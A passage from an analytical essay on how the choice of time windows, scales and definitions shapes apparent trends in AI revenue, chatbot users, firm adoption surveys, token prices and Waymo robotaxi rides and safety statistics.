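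The year-on-year comparisons show a mild speed-up, with a slope ratio of about 1.2 between the first and third rows. The half-yearly comparisons give a ratio of 1.45. Both are correct, because the factor of 14 is the product of the growth factors for a slower half-year and a faster one.

Todd asked whether Anthropic would keep growing at its own pace or slow to OpenAI's once it could no longer take market share. By mid-2026 it had not slowed to OpenAI's pace. If OpenAI kept growing 3.5 times a year and Anthropic had between a third and a half of the two companies' first-quarter revenue, their combined revenue grew at an annualised 9 to 13 times in the second quarter, compared with Todd's 8. This estimate is rough because OpenAI's growth rate and Anthropic's share are both assumptions. The surge may also have been brief. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the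 filing that growth slowed in the third quarter, though he expects it to pick up again in the fourth. Anthropic warned investors that its growth rate "may not be sustainable".

User counts would have missed much of this growth. Kahawatungu reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much in total. Over the same twelve months, the number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900. That count includes both new customers and existing ones whose spending reached $100,000, so it can rise sharply even if nobody new signs up.

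### Run rates and annualised growth

AI companies often describe their size by a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company might multiply its last month by 12 or its last quarter by 4. For a fast-growing company, the result is far above the revenue of any actual year. If revenue grows steadily by a factor of F a year, then

run rate ÷ revenue of the past twelve months = ln F/(1 − 1/F).

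The ratio of run rate to revenue over the previous twelve months is 1.6 when revenue triples each year and 2.6 when it grows tenfold. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 implied an annual run rate of $46 billion, while its revenue was $19.7 billion over the twelve months to mid-2026 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Comparing the first figure with the last suggests tenfold growth in half a year, mostly because the two measures differ. Comparing one company's run rate with another's yearly revenue causes the same error.

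Before the filing, outsiders had to rely on figures that Anthropic chose to announce or that sources gave to reporters. Private companies tend to announce a run rate when it reaches a milestone, so the dates are irregular and a bad month may go unreported. Even the public filing left the space for run-rate revenue blank, as Kahawatungu points out, though it included results for six quarters.

A run rate also predicts future revenue less reliably for some products than for others. Most subscribers who paid last month will pay again next month. But Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for each use, and they can cut their use at any time. Such revenue also varies with the length of the month. March has three more days than February in most years, so if daily sales are constant, monthly revenue rises by 11%, which annualises to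 3.4-fold growth.

Annualising a growth rate is riskier than annualising revenue, because it raises the growth factor to a power. Todd reports that Anthropic grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026, which means its run rate tripled in the quarter, since 3⁴ is 81. A quarterly factor 10% lower would give an annualised figure of 53, and one 10% higher would give 119. Todd did not expect the pace to last, because there was not enough computing power to support it.

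Anthropic's growth in 2026 can be expressed as 81, 36 or 14 times a year, depending on whether the comparison is three-month, quarterly or yearly. All three figures are calculated correctly, but the larger two are poor forecasts. If revenue kept growing 36 times a year, it would exceed $400 billion in the second quarter of 2027 alone. An unannualised statement, such as "revenue rose 2.4 times between the first and second quarters", gives the same information without implying that the pace will last a year.

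### Weekly users and the unknown ceiling

Unlike revenue, the number of users has an obvious upper limit, so adoption should eventually follow an S-shaped curve. The curve's ceiling is hard to see in early data. The next table compares an invented exponential that doubles every year with two logistic curves that begin the same way but have different ceilings.

| Year | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
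|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After three years, the lowest curve is only 7% below the exponential, a gap that an ordinary error in counting users could hide. After ten years, the three forecasts differ by a factor of eleven.

A logistic series y grows at the proportional rate r(1 − y/K), where r is its early growth rate and K its ceiling. When adoption has reached 5% of its ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only 5%. To detect that, an analyst would have to measure the growth rate to within a few percent of its value. Few adoption series are that precise, so analysts can detect the ceiling only when a large part of the growth is over.

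OpenAI announced that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025. The three doublings took roughly ten months, six months and seven and a half months, so growth sped up and then slowed. An analysis that runs from November 2023 to February 2025 will find an acceleration, but one that runs from August 2024 to October 2025 will find a slowdown. Neither an exponential nor a logistic curve fits all four points exactly, because the percentage growth rate never rises on either.

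A logistic curve passes exactly through the last three points, with a ceiling of about 1.6 billion weekly users. This ceiling is very sensitive to the dates used, and ChatGPT may have reached each of the round numbers OpenAI announced some weeks before the announcement. Moving only the 800 million date one month earlier raises the ceiling to 2.8 billion, while moving only the 400 million date one month earlier lowers it to 1.0 billion and implies that growth was nearly over by the end of 2025. The world's population sets an outer limit of about 8 billion, but that limit would have slowed growth by only 10% at 800 million users.

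### The Census Bureau's broader question

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the main source on AI use by American firms. From September 2023 to October 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The Bureau revised this question on November 17, 2025, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and has since asked about AI use in any business function, including marketing, accounting and administration.

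According to the think tank EIG, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025 under the old wording of the survey question. The new wording gave 17.3%. Joining the two series makes adoption appear to rise by 73% in about six weeks, or more than 100-fold at an annual rate. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to uses that firms already had but the old question didn't cover.

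Most charts now mark the break, so few readers will mistake the jump for growth. A less obvious error remains even after an analyst separates the two series, because the broader question counts more firms at every date and so enlarges each later gain. The Federal Reserve (2026) calculates that adoption grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year before the revision. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* states that the national rate on the new question had reached 19.8% by May 3, 2026. The table compares the two periods in three ways.

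| Measure | Last year of the old question | New question, November 2025 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points a year | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| The same, with new answers divided by 1.73 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Growth a year | 68% | 34% |

In raw percentage points, adoption seems to have sped up by a factor of 1.4. With the new answers converted to the level of the old ones, it slowed slightly. Its proportional growth rate halved. The proportional comparison needs no conversion factor, because multiplying a whole series by a constant doesn't change its growth rate. But it assumes that AI use in marketing and accounting spreads at the same proportional rate as AI use in production, and no firms answered both questions over a long enough period to test that. The comparison also uses less than six months of the new series, so the slowdown is tentative.

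The ratio between the rates from the two questions can vary widely. In European surveys, five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. The St. Louis Fed calculates that the European pattern would predict a US rate of about 45% in October 2025, while the new question gave 17%. The Fed suggests that the European survey records more use because it lists eight specific technologies instead of giving a few examples.

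The old series shows some evidence of real acceleration. Dror Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted two joined lines and found that the slope rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. He labels the result exploratory because he used the data to choose the breakpoint. The early part of any S-curve also steepens when plotted in percentage points, so some of this increase would appear even without a change in the underlying rate. Starting from 4.6%, Poleg's two slopes imply that adoption reached about 5.4% at the breakpoint and 10.3% in October 2025. On a logarithmic scale, the slope still increases, but by a factor of about 2.4 instead of 3.7.

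Whether AI adoption appears to be accelerating can also depend on how firms are weighted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but that those firms employed 32% of workers. If large firms adopt AI before small ones, growth in the employment-weighted share will speed up and slow down earlier than growth in the unweighted share.

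### The falling price of a token

AI companies usually charge software developers by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. To measure how fast prices fall, Epoch AI found the cheapest model that matched a given score on a benchmark, such as GPT-4's score on a set of science questions. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of that price over time. Across six benchmarks and many score levels, the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. When Epoch AI used only data from January 2024 onward, the median rose to 200.

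The second figure is four times the first, but the slope on a logarithmic scale is only 1.35 times as steep (ln 200/ln 50). The price halved every 65 days in the full data and every 48 days in the later data. Epoch AI concluded that price falls had recently accelerated, and noted that the rates rose even for score levels that models had reached before 2024. It cautioned that the fastest falls might not last.

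A steep price decline is more likely to appear by chance in the later window. Prices at a fixed score fall in steps, whenever a cheaper model appears, and Epoch AI accepted trends with as few as four data points. The next table compares only the first and last price in each period, using Epoch AI's prices for matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, the science test.

| Period | Price per million tokens | Fall per year |
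|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to December 2024 | $37.50 to $0.12 | 27 times |
| February to December 2024 | $6.00 to $0.12 | 136 times |
| May to December 2024 | $0.13 to $0.12 | 1.1 times |

Prices seem to fall five times as fast if the window starts in February 2024 rather than in 2023. If it starts in May, the fall disappears, because Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had just cut the price to 13 cents and nothing much cheaper followed that year. Epoch AI's fitted line, which shows prices falling about 40-fold a year over the whole period, is less sensitive to the start date because it uses all the points. Epoch AI's median over many score levels is steadier still, but those levels often share the same few cheap models, so they are not independent evidence that the fall sped up.

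Later studies find that prices fall more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten a year, and an Epoch AI article of September 2026 gives a factor of 13. The difference between the earlier figure of 200 and 13 does not show a slowdown, because the studies hold different things constant. Epoch AI's earlier study left out reasoning models, which use many more tokens per answer, while its later work measures the cost of completing tasks by the cheapest available route. By any of these methods, part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware.

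### Price per token and price per task

*The Price of Intelligence* measures how fast prices fell across the whole market, not only for the cheapest model at each level. A simple index follows each model's own price from month to month. From January 2025 to July 2026, this index fell by 0.07 a year in natural logarithms, or about 7%, because companies rarely change the price of an existing model. Improvement comes through new models that cost about as much as the ones they surpass, which the simple index doesn't capture.

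The paper therefore uses a hedonic index, which estimates how the price would have changed for a model of constant capability. It fits

log price = α + β × capability + month effect

to the models on sale, so the month effects trace the price at a fixed level of capability. The change in the index is the change in the average log price minus β times the change in average capability. The average log price rose by 0.07 a year, and the gain in capability was worth 0.58, which leaves a fall of 0.51, or about 40% a year. The 95% interval runs from 0.11 to 0.89.

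Moving the start or end date almost always changes this rate, because the index fell in bursts. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025. The index fell by 0.81 over the eleven months to December 2025, then rose by 0.05 in the first seven months of 2026, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28. A series that moves in steps will often be flat for half a year, so these seven months don't show that prices have stopped falling.

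The scale used to measure capability matters as much as the dates. Six of the ten benchmarks that link old models to new ones behaved differently for models released in different years, possibly because the newer models' training data included the questions. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but one version of the index then fell by 0.38 a year instead of 0.89. The index depends on the size of the gaps between models, which can change even when the ranking doesn't.

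Buyers care more about the cost of completing a task than about the price of a token, and a model that thinks for longer can make a task more expensive even as tokens get cheaper. In its first version, published in August 2026, *The Price of Intelligence* reported that token prices kept falling but the price per completed task had stopped falling. The November revision withdraws that claim. The paper fits its regression to a window of several months, moves the window forward a month at a time and joins up the results. The next table shows how the result for the price per task changes with the length of that window.

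| Months in each regression | Period the result covers | Change per year, in logs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | September 2025 to July 2026 | +0.79 | −0.16 to +1.75 |
| 13 | March to July 2026 | −0.48 | −1.45 to +0.62 |
| All available | April 2025 to July 2026 | +0.31 | −0.61 to +1.45 |

The price per task more than doubles in a year when measured with seven-month windows, but falls by 38% with thirteen-month windows. The price per token falls in both cases, by 0.31 and 0.51 respectively. The gap between the per-task and per-token trends is therefore wide with seven-month windows and almost absent with thirteen-month ones.

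The reversal has two causes that the table can't separate. A longer window smooths the data more, but it also needs more months of data before its first result, so the thirteen-month version covers only the spring and summer of 2026. All three intervals include zero in any case. The token count per task is the weakest part of the data, because an outside firm measured it only once, in July or August 2026. The paper applies that count to every earlier month, so it can't detect a change in how many tokens a given model uses.

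The revision also corrected the per-token result, which had a problem similar to the Census survey's. The first version had estimated a fall of 0.73 a year because it included August 2026. That month's prices came from live web pages, while all the earlier ones came from archived copies. Among the 203 models with a price in both July and August, the median change was zero. The index had fallen mainly because the list of models changed.

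Accounting for price trends can reverse a conclusion drawn from revenue. Revenue is price times quantity, so its logarithmic growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of price and quantity. Over the past few years, price has fallen while quantity has risen. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had dropped by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, and that its finance chief would prefer to charge business customers for completed work instead of tokens.

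Anthropic's yearly revenue growth factor rose from 11.9 to 14, or from 2.47 to 2.64 in logarithms. Suppose that the price of AI of constant quality fell by 0.51 a year in logarithms (about 40%) during the first comparison and not at all during the second. The quantity sold would then have grown by a factor of about 20 in the first and 14 in the second, so its growth would have slowed while revenue growth sped up.

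## Autonomous driving

Driverless taxis (robotaxis) have gone through more rounds of optimism and disappointment than most uses of AI. Rides are a simple unit for measuring deployment, since a ride in 2026 is much the same as one in 2023, and a state regulator publishes part of the data. Analysts can still find either a boom or a stall in the same few years, depending on which dates they choose.

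### Waymo's rides per week

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. In May 2023, Waymo (2023) reported over 10,000 trips a week and aimed for ten times as many by the following summer. Some of the 2023 trips were free because Waymo was still waiting for a permit to charge riders in San Francisco. Silicon UK's *Waymo Doubles Weekly Paid Robotaxi Trips Since May* reports 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, and Mathews (2024), in *Alphabet's robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership*, reported 100,000 on August 20, so Waymo met its target. Later figures come from Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) and from Alphabet's quarterly results, as reported by OODA Loop's *Alphabet's Waymo Logging 150,000 Robotaxi Rides And 1 Million Miles A Week* (2024), Human Progress, 9to5Google (2026) and TechCentral.ie's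 *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown*.

| Date | Rides a week (more than) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | Waymo |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | Silicon UK |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | Mathews |
| October 2024 | 150,000 | OODA Loop |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | Human Progress |
| February 2026 | 400,000 | Waymo |
| April 2026 | 500,000 | 9to5Google |
| October 2026 | 500,000 | TechCentral.ie |

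Every figure is a minimum, and some are further below the true number than others. Waymo told the California regulator in an undated filing that it provided more than 450,000 paid trips a week in four states. Those states don't include Florida, where Waymo had launched in Miami by February 2026, so the filing probably predates the announcement of 400,000. The repeated figure of 500,000 in October therefore doesn't prove that growth had stopped.

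The next table gives growth over several windows, treating the limits as exact.

| Window | Weekly rides added each month | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 to May 2024 | 3,300 | 5.2 |
| May to October 2024 | 20,000 | 3.2 |
| October 2024 to April 2025 | 17,000 | 8.1 |
| April 2025 to April 2026 | 21,000 | 12 |
| May 2023 to April 2026 | 14,000 | 6.2 |

On a linear scale, growth sped up sharply in spring 2024 and then held nearly steady, with weekly rides rising by about 20,000 each month. On a logarithmic scale, growth has slowed since late 2024, with the doubling time lengthening from three months to twelve. Both descriptions are correct. The 6.2-month doubling time in the last row averages over the slowdown, so it doesn't match the growth rate before or after it.

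A slowdown is even harder to see in cumulative totals. In May 2025, Human Progress relayed a statement that Waymo had reached 10 million trips, double the total of five months earlier. But 5 million trips in five months is about 230,000 a week, so the total would have doubled even if weekly trips had stayed constant at that rate.

### California's monthly counts

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, publishes ride counts from companies' quarterly filings, so Waymo can't pick the dates. The Driverless Digest's *What CPUC Data Reveals About Waymo's Deadheading and Utilization*, using data to September 2025, found that Waymo's California trips had grown roughly 3-fold in one year and 26-fold in two. *Waymo surpasses 1 million monthly rides in California* (Donnelly, 2025) gives the one-year rise more exactly, as 182%. *Waymo's California Rides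 Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 rides in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. Working backwards from that count gives a rough yearly series.

| Year to September | Rides in the month, start to end | Monthly rides added | Growth factor | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 39,000 to 360,000 | 320,000 | 9.2 | 3.7 |
| 2025 | 360,000 to 1.02 million | 660,000 | 2.8 | 8.0 |
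| 2026 | 1.02 to 1.53 million | 510,000 | 1.5 | 21 |

Driverless taxi use in California has grown more slowly each year in proportional terms, but in absolute terms its growth sped up in the second year and slowed in the third. Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* charts the miles passengers travelled, which stayed under half a million a month until mid-2024 and then climbed to nearly five million by September 2025. On that linear chart, growth seems to take off in mid-2024, but the fastest proportional growth came mostly earlier, in the part that looks flat.

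Most of the growth in the final year also came in one quarter. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* lists 3.9 million requested trips in the last quarter of 2025, 40% more than in the quarter before. Waymo fulfilled 95.5% of them, or about 3.7 million rides. The third quarter of 2026 had 4.08 million rides, so growth was 53% over four quarters but only 10% over the last three.

Within 2026, the results are even more erratic. Weekly rides fell from 330,400 in April to about 315,000 in June and 288,000 in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September. September was 8% above April, a growth rate of about 20% a year. Measured from the July and August average instead, growth to September was more than fivefold a year. Hubbard links the dip to a pause in freeway rides that lasted over two months. He also warns that protests in Los Angeles reduced ridership in the summer of 2025, which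 inflates year-on-year growth for July and August.

Counting only paid rides can distort the measured trend. Waymo began carrying passengers in a new vehicle in June 2026 but could not yet charge for those rides in California, according to Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026). As more of the new cars joined the fleet, the count of paid rides would have fallen further behind the count of all rides.

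### Cities, cars and rides per car

Weekly rides equal the number of cities times cars per city times weekly rides per car, so the doublings in each factor add up to the doublings in the total.

Waymo rarely publishes its fleet size. In May 2023, it had "a couple hundred cars" in each of its two service areas, according to SelfDrivingCars360. TechSpot gives about 700 cars in four cities for August 2024. Particle.news' *Waymo Fleet Jumps in California as Tesla Extends Austin Robotaxi Service* gives 1,500 for May 2025, when Waymo was still in four cities. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, adds up Bloomberg's city figures and gets at least 3,800 cars in 14 metropolitan areas on September 1, 2026.

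The September ride total can only be estimated. About 2,100 of the 3,800 cars were in California, where each provided roughly 170 rides a week. If cars elsewhere were as busy, Waymo provided about 650,000 rides a week, and if they were half as busy, about 500,000. Herger's own estimate of around 4 million rides a month, or over 900,000 a week, is almost certainly too high. It is based on 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area alone, but all of California averaged under 1.3 million a month in July and August.

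| Date | Cities | Cars | Rides a week | Rides per car a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 2 | 400 | 10,000 | 25 |
| August 2024 | 4 | 700 | 100,000 | 143 |
| April to May 2025 | 4 | 1,500 | 250,000 | 167 |
| September 2026 | 14 | 3,800 | 500,000 to 650,000 | 130 to 170 |

In doublings, the growth divides as follows.

| Period | Total | Cities | Cars per city | Rides per car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
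| May 2023 to August 2024 | 3.3 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 2.5 |
| August 2024 to spring 2025 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Spring 2025 to September 2026 | 1.0 to 1.4 | 1.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 to 0 |

Growth in rides per car slowed the most. Rides per car rose almost sixfold in the first period and have been roughly flat since. The 2023 fleet figure is vague, but a fleet of 300 or 500 would lead to the same conclusion. Much of the early rise came from Waymo using its existing cars more once it could open its service. In May 2023 it had tens of thousands of people on a waiting list in San Francisco, and California approved full commercial service there that August. This kind of gain can happen only once, because a car that already gives 24 rides a day has little idle time left.

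Waymo's fleet has followed a different pattern, doubling in about 19 months at first, then in 8, then in 12. Since 2024, growth in rides has depended on adding cars. About 1,400 of the 2,300 cars added between May 2025 and September 2026 went to the four cities Waymo already served. The average number of cars per city fell only because the ten new cities have small fleets.

Waymo now seems to have added some of those cars ahead of demand. In the third quarter of 2026, its cars drove 18% more miles in California than in the second quarter, while rides fell by 3% and the share of miles without a passenger rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard lists weak summer demand, preparation for new territory and a disrupted freeway network as possible reasons, but the filings don't show how much each contributed. Over a year, miles driven nearly doubled while rides grew by about half, so an analyst's estimate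 of Waymo's growth depends on which measure they track.

Revenue is even less informative. Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) reports that Other Bets, the Alphabet segment that contains Waymo, had revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 8% in a year. Two years earlier, the segment's revenue was $388 million. The segment also includes an internet-access business, so its total revenue could stay flat even if Waymo's grew quickly.

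### California's disengagement reports

Before robotaxis had many passengers, the most quoted measure of progress was miles per disengagement, where a disengagement is a handover of control from the self-driving system to a human. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies that test self-driving cars on the state's public roads to report disengagements every year. Companies must count a handover if the technology failed or if safety required the test driver to take over immediately, but can leave out routine ones, such as the planned end of a test.

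The second condition requires judgement. A cautious company that tells its drivers to intervene early records more events than a bold one with the same software. Companies also choose where to test, which affects the event rate even when every report is honest. In an invented example, a company drives 100,000 miles in each of two years. In year one, events occur once per 10,000 miles on easy roads and once per 1,000 miles in cities. In year two, both rates halve.

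| | Easy miles | City miles | Events | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 90,000 | 10,000 | 9 + 10 = 19 | 5,260 |
| Year two | 20,000 | 80,000 | 1 + 40 = 41 | 2,440 |
| Year two's rates on year one's roads | 90,000 | 10,000 | 4.5 + 5 = 9.5 | 10,530 |

Miles per event fall by more than half, although the system became twice as good on both kinds of road. The overall rate is an average of the rates on each kind of road, weighted by miles, and a larger share of the miles is now on roads where events are common. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The last row removes it by applying the new rates to the old mix of roads. Outsiders can't make this correction from the published reports, because the reports don't break down each company's miles by type of road.

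Waymo's reported miles per disengagement fell by almost three quarters between 2020 and 2021. It reported 21 disengagements in 628,839 miles for 2020, or one per 29,945 miles, and 292 in about 2.3 million miles for 2021, or one per 7,965. Chance can't explain the drop, because even with only 21 events, the plausible range for 2020 is about 20,000 to 48,000 miles per disengagement. Waymo was expanding its tests in San Francisco at the time, so a harder mix of streets is a more likely explanation than software that had become nearly four times worse, though the reports alone aren't enough to confirm this.

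The measure also disappears as the technology matures. A driverless car has no test driver to take over, and the annual reports cover only testing, so they leave out the commercial rides that now make up most of Waymo's service. The closest current equivalent is a remote assistance stop, when remote staff help a stuck car. Waymo reported 161,824 of these in California in the third quarter of 2026. Whether the system needed more help than in the previous quarter depends on whether the analyst divides stops by miles or by rides. According to Hubbard, the rate was 4.9 per 1,000 miles in both quarters, but stops per ride rose by about a fifth because the cars drove more miles for each ride.

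### How many miles a crash rate needs

Crashes matter more than handovers and are harder to exclude by changing a definition, but serious ones are rare. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate r per mile, the probability of none in m miles is e^(−rm). An analyst can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this probability less than 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, zero events in m miles means the analyst can rule out rates above about 3/m. A company with 5 million miles and no deaths can therefore claim only that its rate is below about 60 deaths per 100 million miles.

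In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to the American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. To show a lower rate with 95% confidence, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to do this. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would require roughly 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles at the American rate. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before putting the cars into service.

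Waymo has now passed the first of these distances, with more than 300 million fully autonomous miles by late October 2026, according to AlphaSense's *Alphabet Inc Earnings*. But the 275 million applies only to a record without deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo didn't cause the crash, but the human death rate also includes drivers who weren't at fault. With one death, the bound rises from 3/m to 4.7/m, which for 300 million miles is 1.6 per 100 million, above the human rate. Waymo would need to reach about 435 million miles with no further deaths to pass the same test.

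Measuring a trend in crash rates takes even more data than measuring a single rate. If two rates are based on a and b crashes, the standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is √(1/a + 1/b). To have a good chance of confirming that a rate has halved over equal distances, an analyst needs about 50 crashes in the first period and 25 in the second. Detecting acceleration in safety takes at least three periods, because the analyst has to compare the speed of the second improvement with that of the first. No robotaxi company has had enough deaths or serious injuries for that comparison.

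### Waymo's safety record

Minor collisions are common enough to show a trend. The CPUC counts any contact, however slight. The next table combines figures from Robotaxi Tracker and Hubbard.

| Quarter | Collisions per 100,000 rides in California |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 6.2 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 7.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 6.9 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4.9 |

The rise of 15% in late 2025 is small enough to be chance. The fall of 29% between the last two quarters, from 291 collisions to 201, is too large to be chance, although random variation means the true fall could be anywhere from about 15% to 40%. Collisions per mile fell by 41%, but part of that is due to the extra miles driven without passengers. Those miles involve no pick-ups or drop-offs, during which 42% of the collisions at the worst locations in late 2025 happened. Because the fall followed three flat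 quarters, it isn't yet enough to establish a trend.

Waymo claims, based on its own comparison with human drivers, that its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million miles. The result depends on the human baseline. Human drivers often don't report small bumps, whereas Waymo has to, so only severe crashes can be compared like for like. A national average is also a poor baseline for cars that operate mainly in a few warm cities.

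The insurer Swiss Re provided a partly independent check. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with the claims expected from human drivers in the same areas. They found 2 bodily injury claims where they expected 26, a 92% reduction. A count of 2 is compatible with a true average from 0.2 to 7.2, so the reduction could be as small as 72% or as large as 99%. Claims data don't rely on Waymo's judgment of what counts as a crash, though Waymo employees were among the study's co-authors.

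These ranges assume that crashes are independent, but every Waymo car runs much the same software. Roy reported in 2024 that Waymo had recalled its vehicles after two had minor collisions in Phoenix in quick succession. The software error, in predicting how a towed vehicle would move, could have affected any car in the fleet. Shared faults make crashes cluster, so the true uncertainty is wider than the formula gives. A new software version can also make data from earlier miles a poor guide to future crash rates.

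Crash rates leave out hazards that don't result in a collision. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the DMV banned the company from the state's freeways, citing its cars' repeated entry into active work zones. Waymo said the construction-zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions, then stopped commercial freeway rides in every city. The ban also shifts the company's mileage toward city streets, which have more minor collisions per mile than freeways, so its overall crash rate may rise even if its driving stays the same.

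### Old forecasts, Cruise and Tesla

Most forecasts from the 2010s were far too early. In 2016, Ford planned to have cars without steering wheels in ride services by 2021, and Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer expected self-driving cars to provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. In 2019, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Waymo announced in 2018 that it would buy up to 20,000 Jaguars over about two years of production, enough for a potential million trips a day. Reaching a million would have required 50 trips per car per day, twice what its California cars make now.

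None of these forecasts extrapolated from ride counts, because there was hardly any ride data. People had seen cars handle ordinary traffic and assumed that the remaining problems were small. Waymo's 2023 forecast of a tenfold increase looked only a year ahead, and the company already had the cars, the waiting list and most of the permits. Its current target of a million rides a week by the end of 2026 is harder to reach. Weekly rides would have to double from 500,000 in April in eight months, while the previous doubling took twelve, and Waymo now has to do this without using freeways.

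The trend in robotaxi deployment depends on which companies are counted. In October 2023, a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet, and California suspended Cruise's licence. Cruise stopped operating, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. A series for Waymo alone leaves out this collapse, whereas a count of robotaxi companies carrying the public in San Francisco would have fallen by half at the end of 2023. Like a chart of record-setting AI models, the Waymo series tracks only the leader, and people choose that company after seeing which ones survived.

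Tesla's figures are hard to compare with either company's. Its safety report for the third quarter of 2024 listed one crash per 7.08 million miles with its Autopilot driver-assistance system, and one per 1.29 million miles when Tesla drivers weren't using it. A human supervises Autopilot throughout, and people use it mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile whoever is driving, so the ratio reflects the type of road as well as the software. If drivers use such systems more in cities as the systems improve, miles per crash could fall for the same reason as in the disengagement example.

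There is less data on Tesla's robotaxis. According to Particle.news, Tesla's Austin pilot covered about 170 square miles in August 2025, compared with Waymo's 90, but still had a safety monitor in each car. In California, Tesla holds none of the state's autonomous vehicle permits and runs its rides under the same licence as a limousine company. Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* points out that this licence does not require Tesla to file the safety data that Waymo must provide. Service areas are weak evidence for Waymo too. The territory in its California filings more than tripled in the third quarter of 2026, but this reflects a new permit more than where people took rides.

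### Windows for "stalled" and "taking off"

Waymo's fastest proportional growth on record was already under way at the end of 2023, but there was good reason to think robotaxis had stalled. The predicted dates had passed, Cruise had shut down, and Waymo reported just over 700,000 rider trips from January to November, about as many as California now sees in two weeks. Robotaxis again appeared to have stalled in 2026, both in California from April to August and in a comparison of Alphabet's April and October announcements.

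The claim that autonomous driving was "taking off" had its best support in October 2024, after rides had tripled in five months. The table below projects the growth rates from that window and some alternatives to April 2026, when the actual figure was 500,000 rides.

| Method, with data up to October 2024 | Forecast for April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exponential from May to October 2024 | 7.8 million |
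| Exponential from May 2023 to October 2024 | 2.6 million |
| Straight line from May to October 2024 | 510,000 |
| Fleet grows at its 2023–24 rate, rides per car stay fixed | 210,000 |

The short window overshoots by a factor of 16 and the long one by a factor of 5. The straight line is almost perfect, but hindsight makes it look better than it was, because an analyst in October 2024 would have needed a reason to expect constant additions, such as a limit on how many cars Waymo could equip each month. The fleet method's forecast is too low because Waymo started adding cars much faster. The method would still have been useful for showing that increases in rides per car accounted for three quarters of the growth up to August 2024 and could not continue to do so.

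### How far the case carries over

Driving is a poor model for AI in general. Waymo needs a physical car for every few dozen daily rides and permission for each new territory, while a company can offer a new chatbot to hundreds of millions of users within days. Driving also requires much higher reliability. METR's usual time horizon is based on a 50% success rate, whereas a robotaxi that averages 166,000 miles between contacts, as Waymo's did in California in the third quarter of 2026, can still lose access to freeways. In programming, the only consequence of a failed attempt is often having to try again. Slow progress from impressive demonstrations to large-scale service is therefore most likely to recur where mistakes are dangerous and nobody checks the work before it takes effect.

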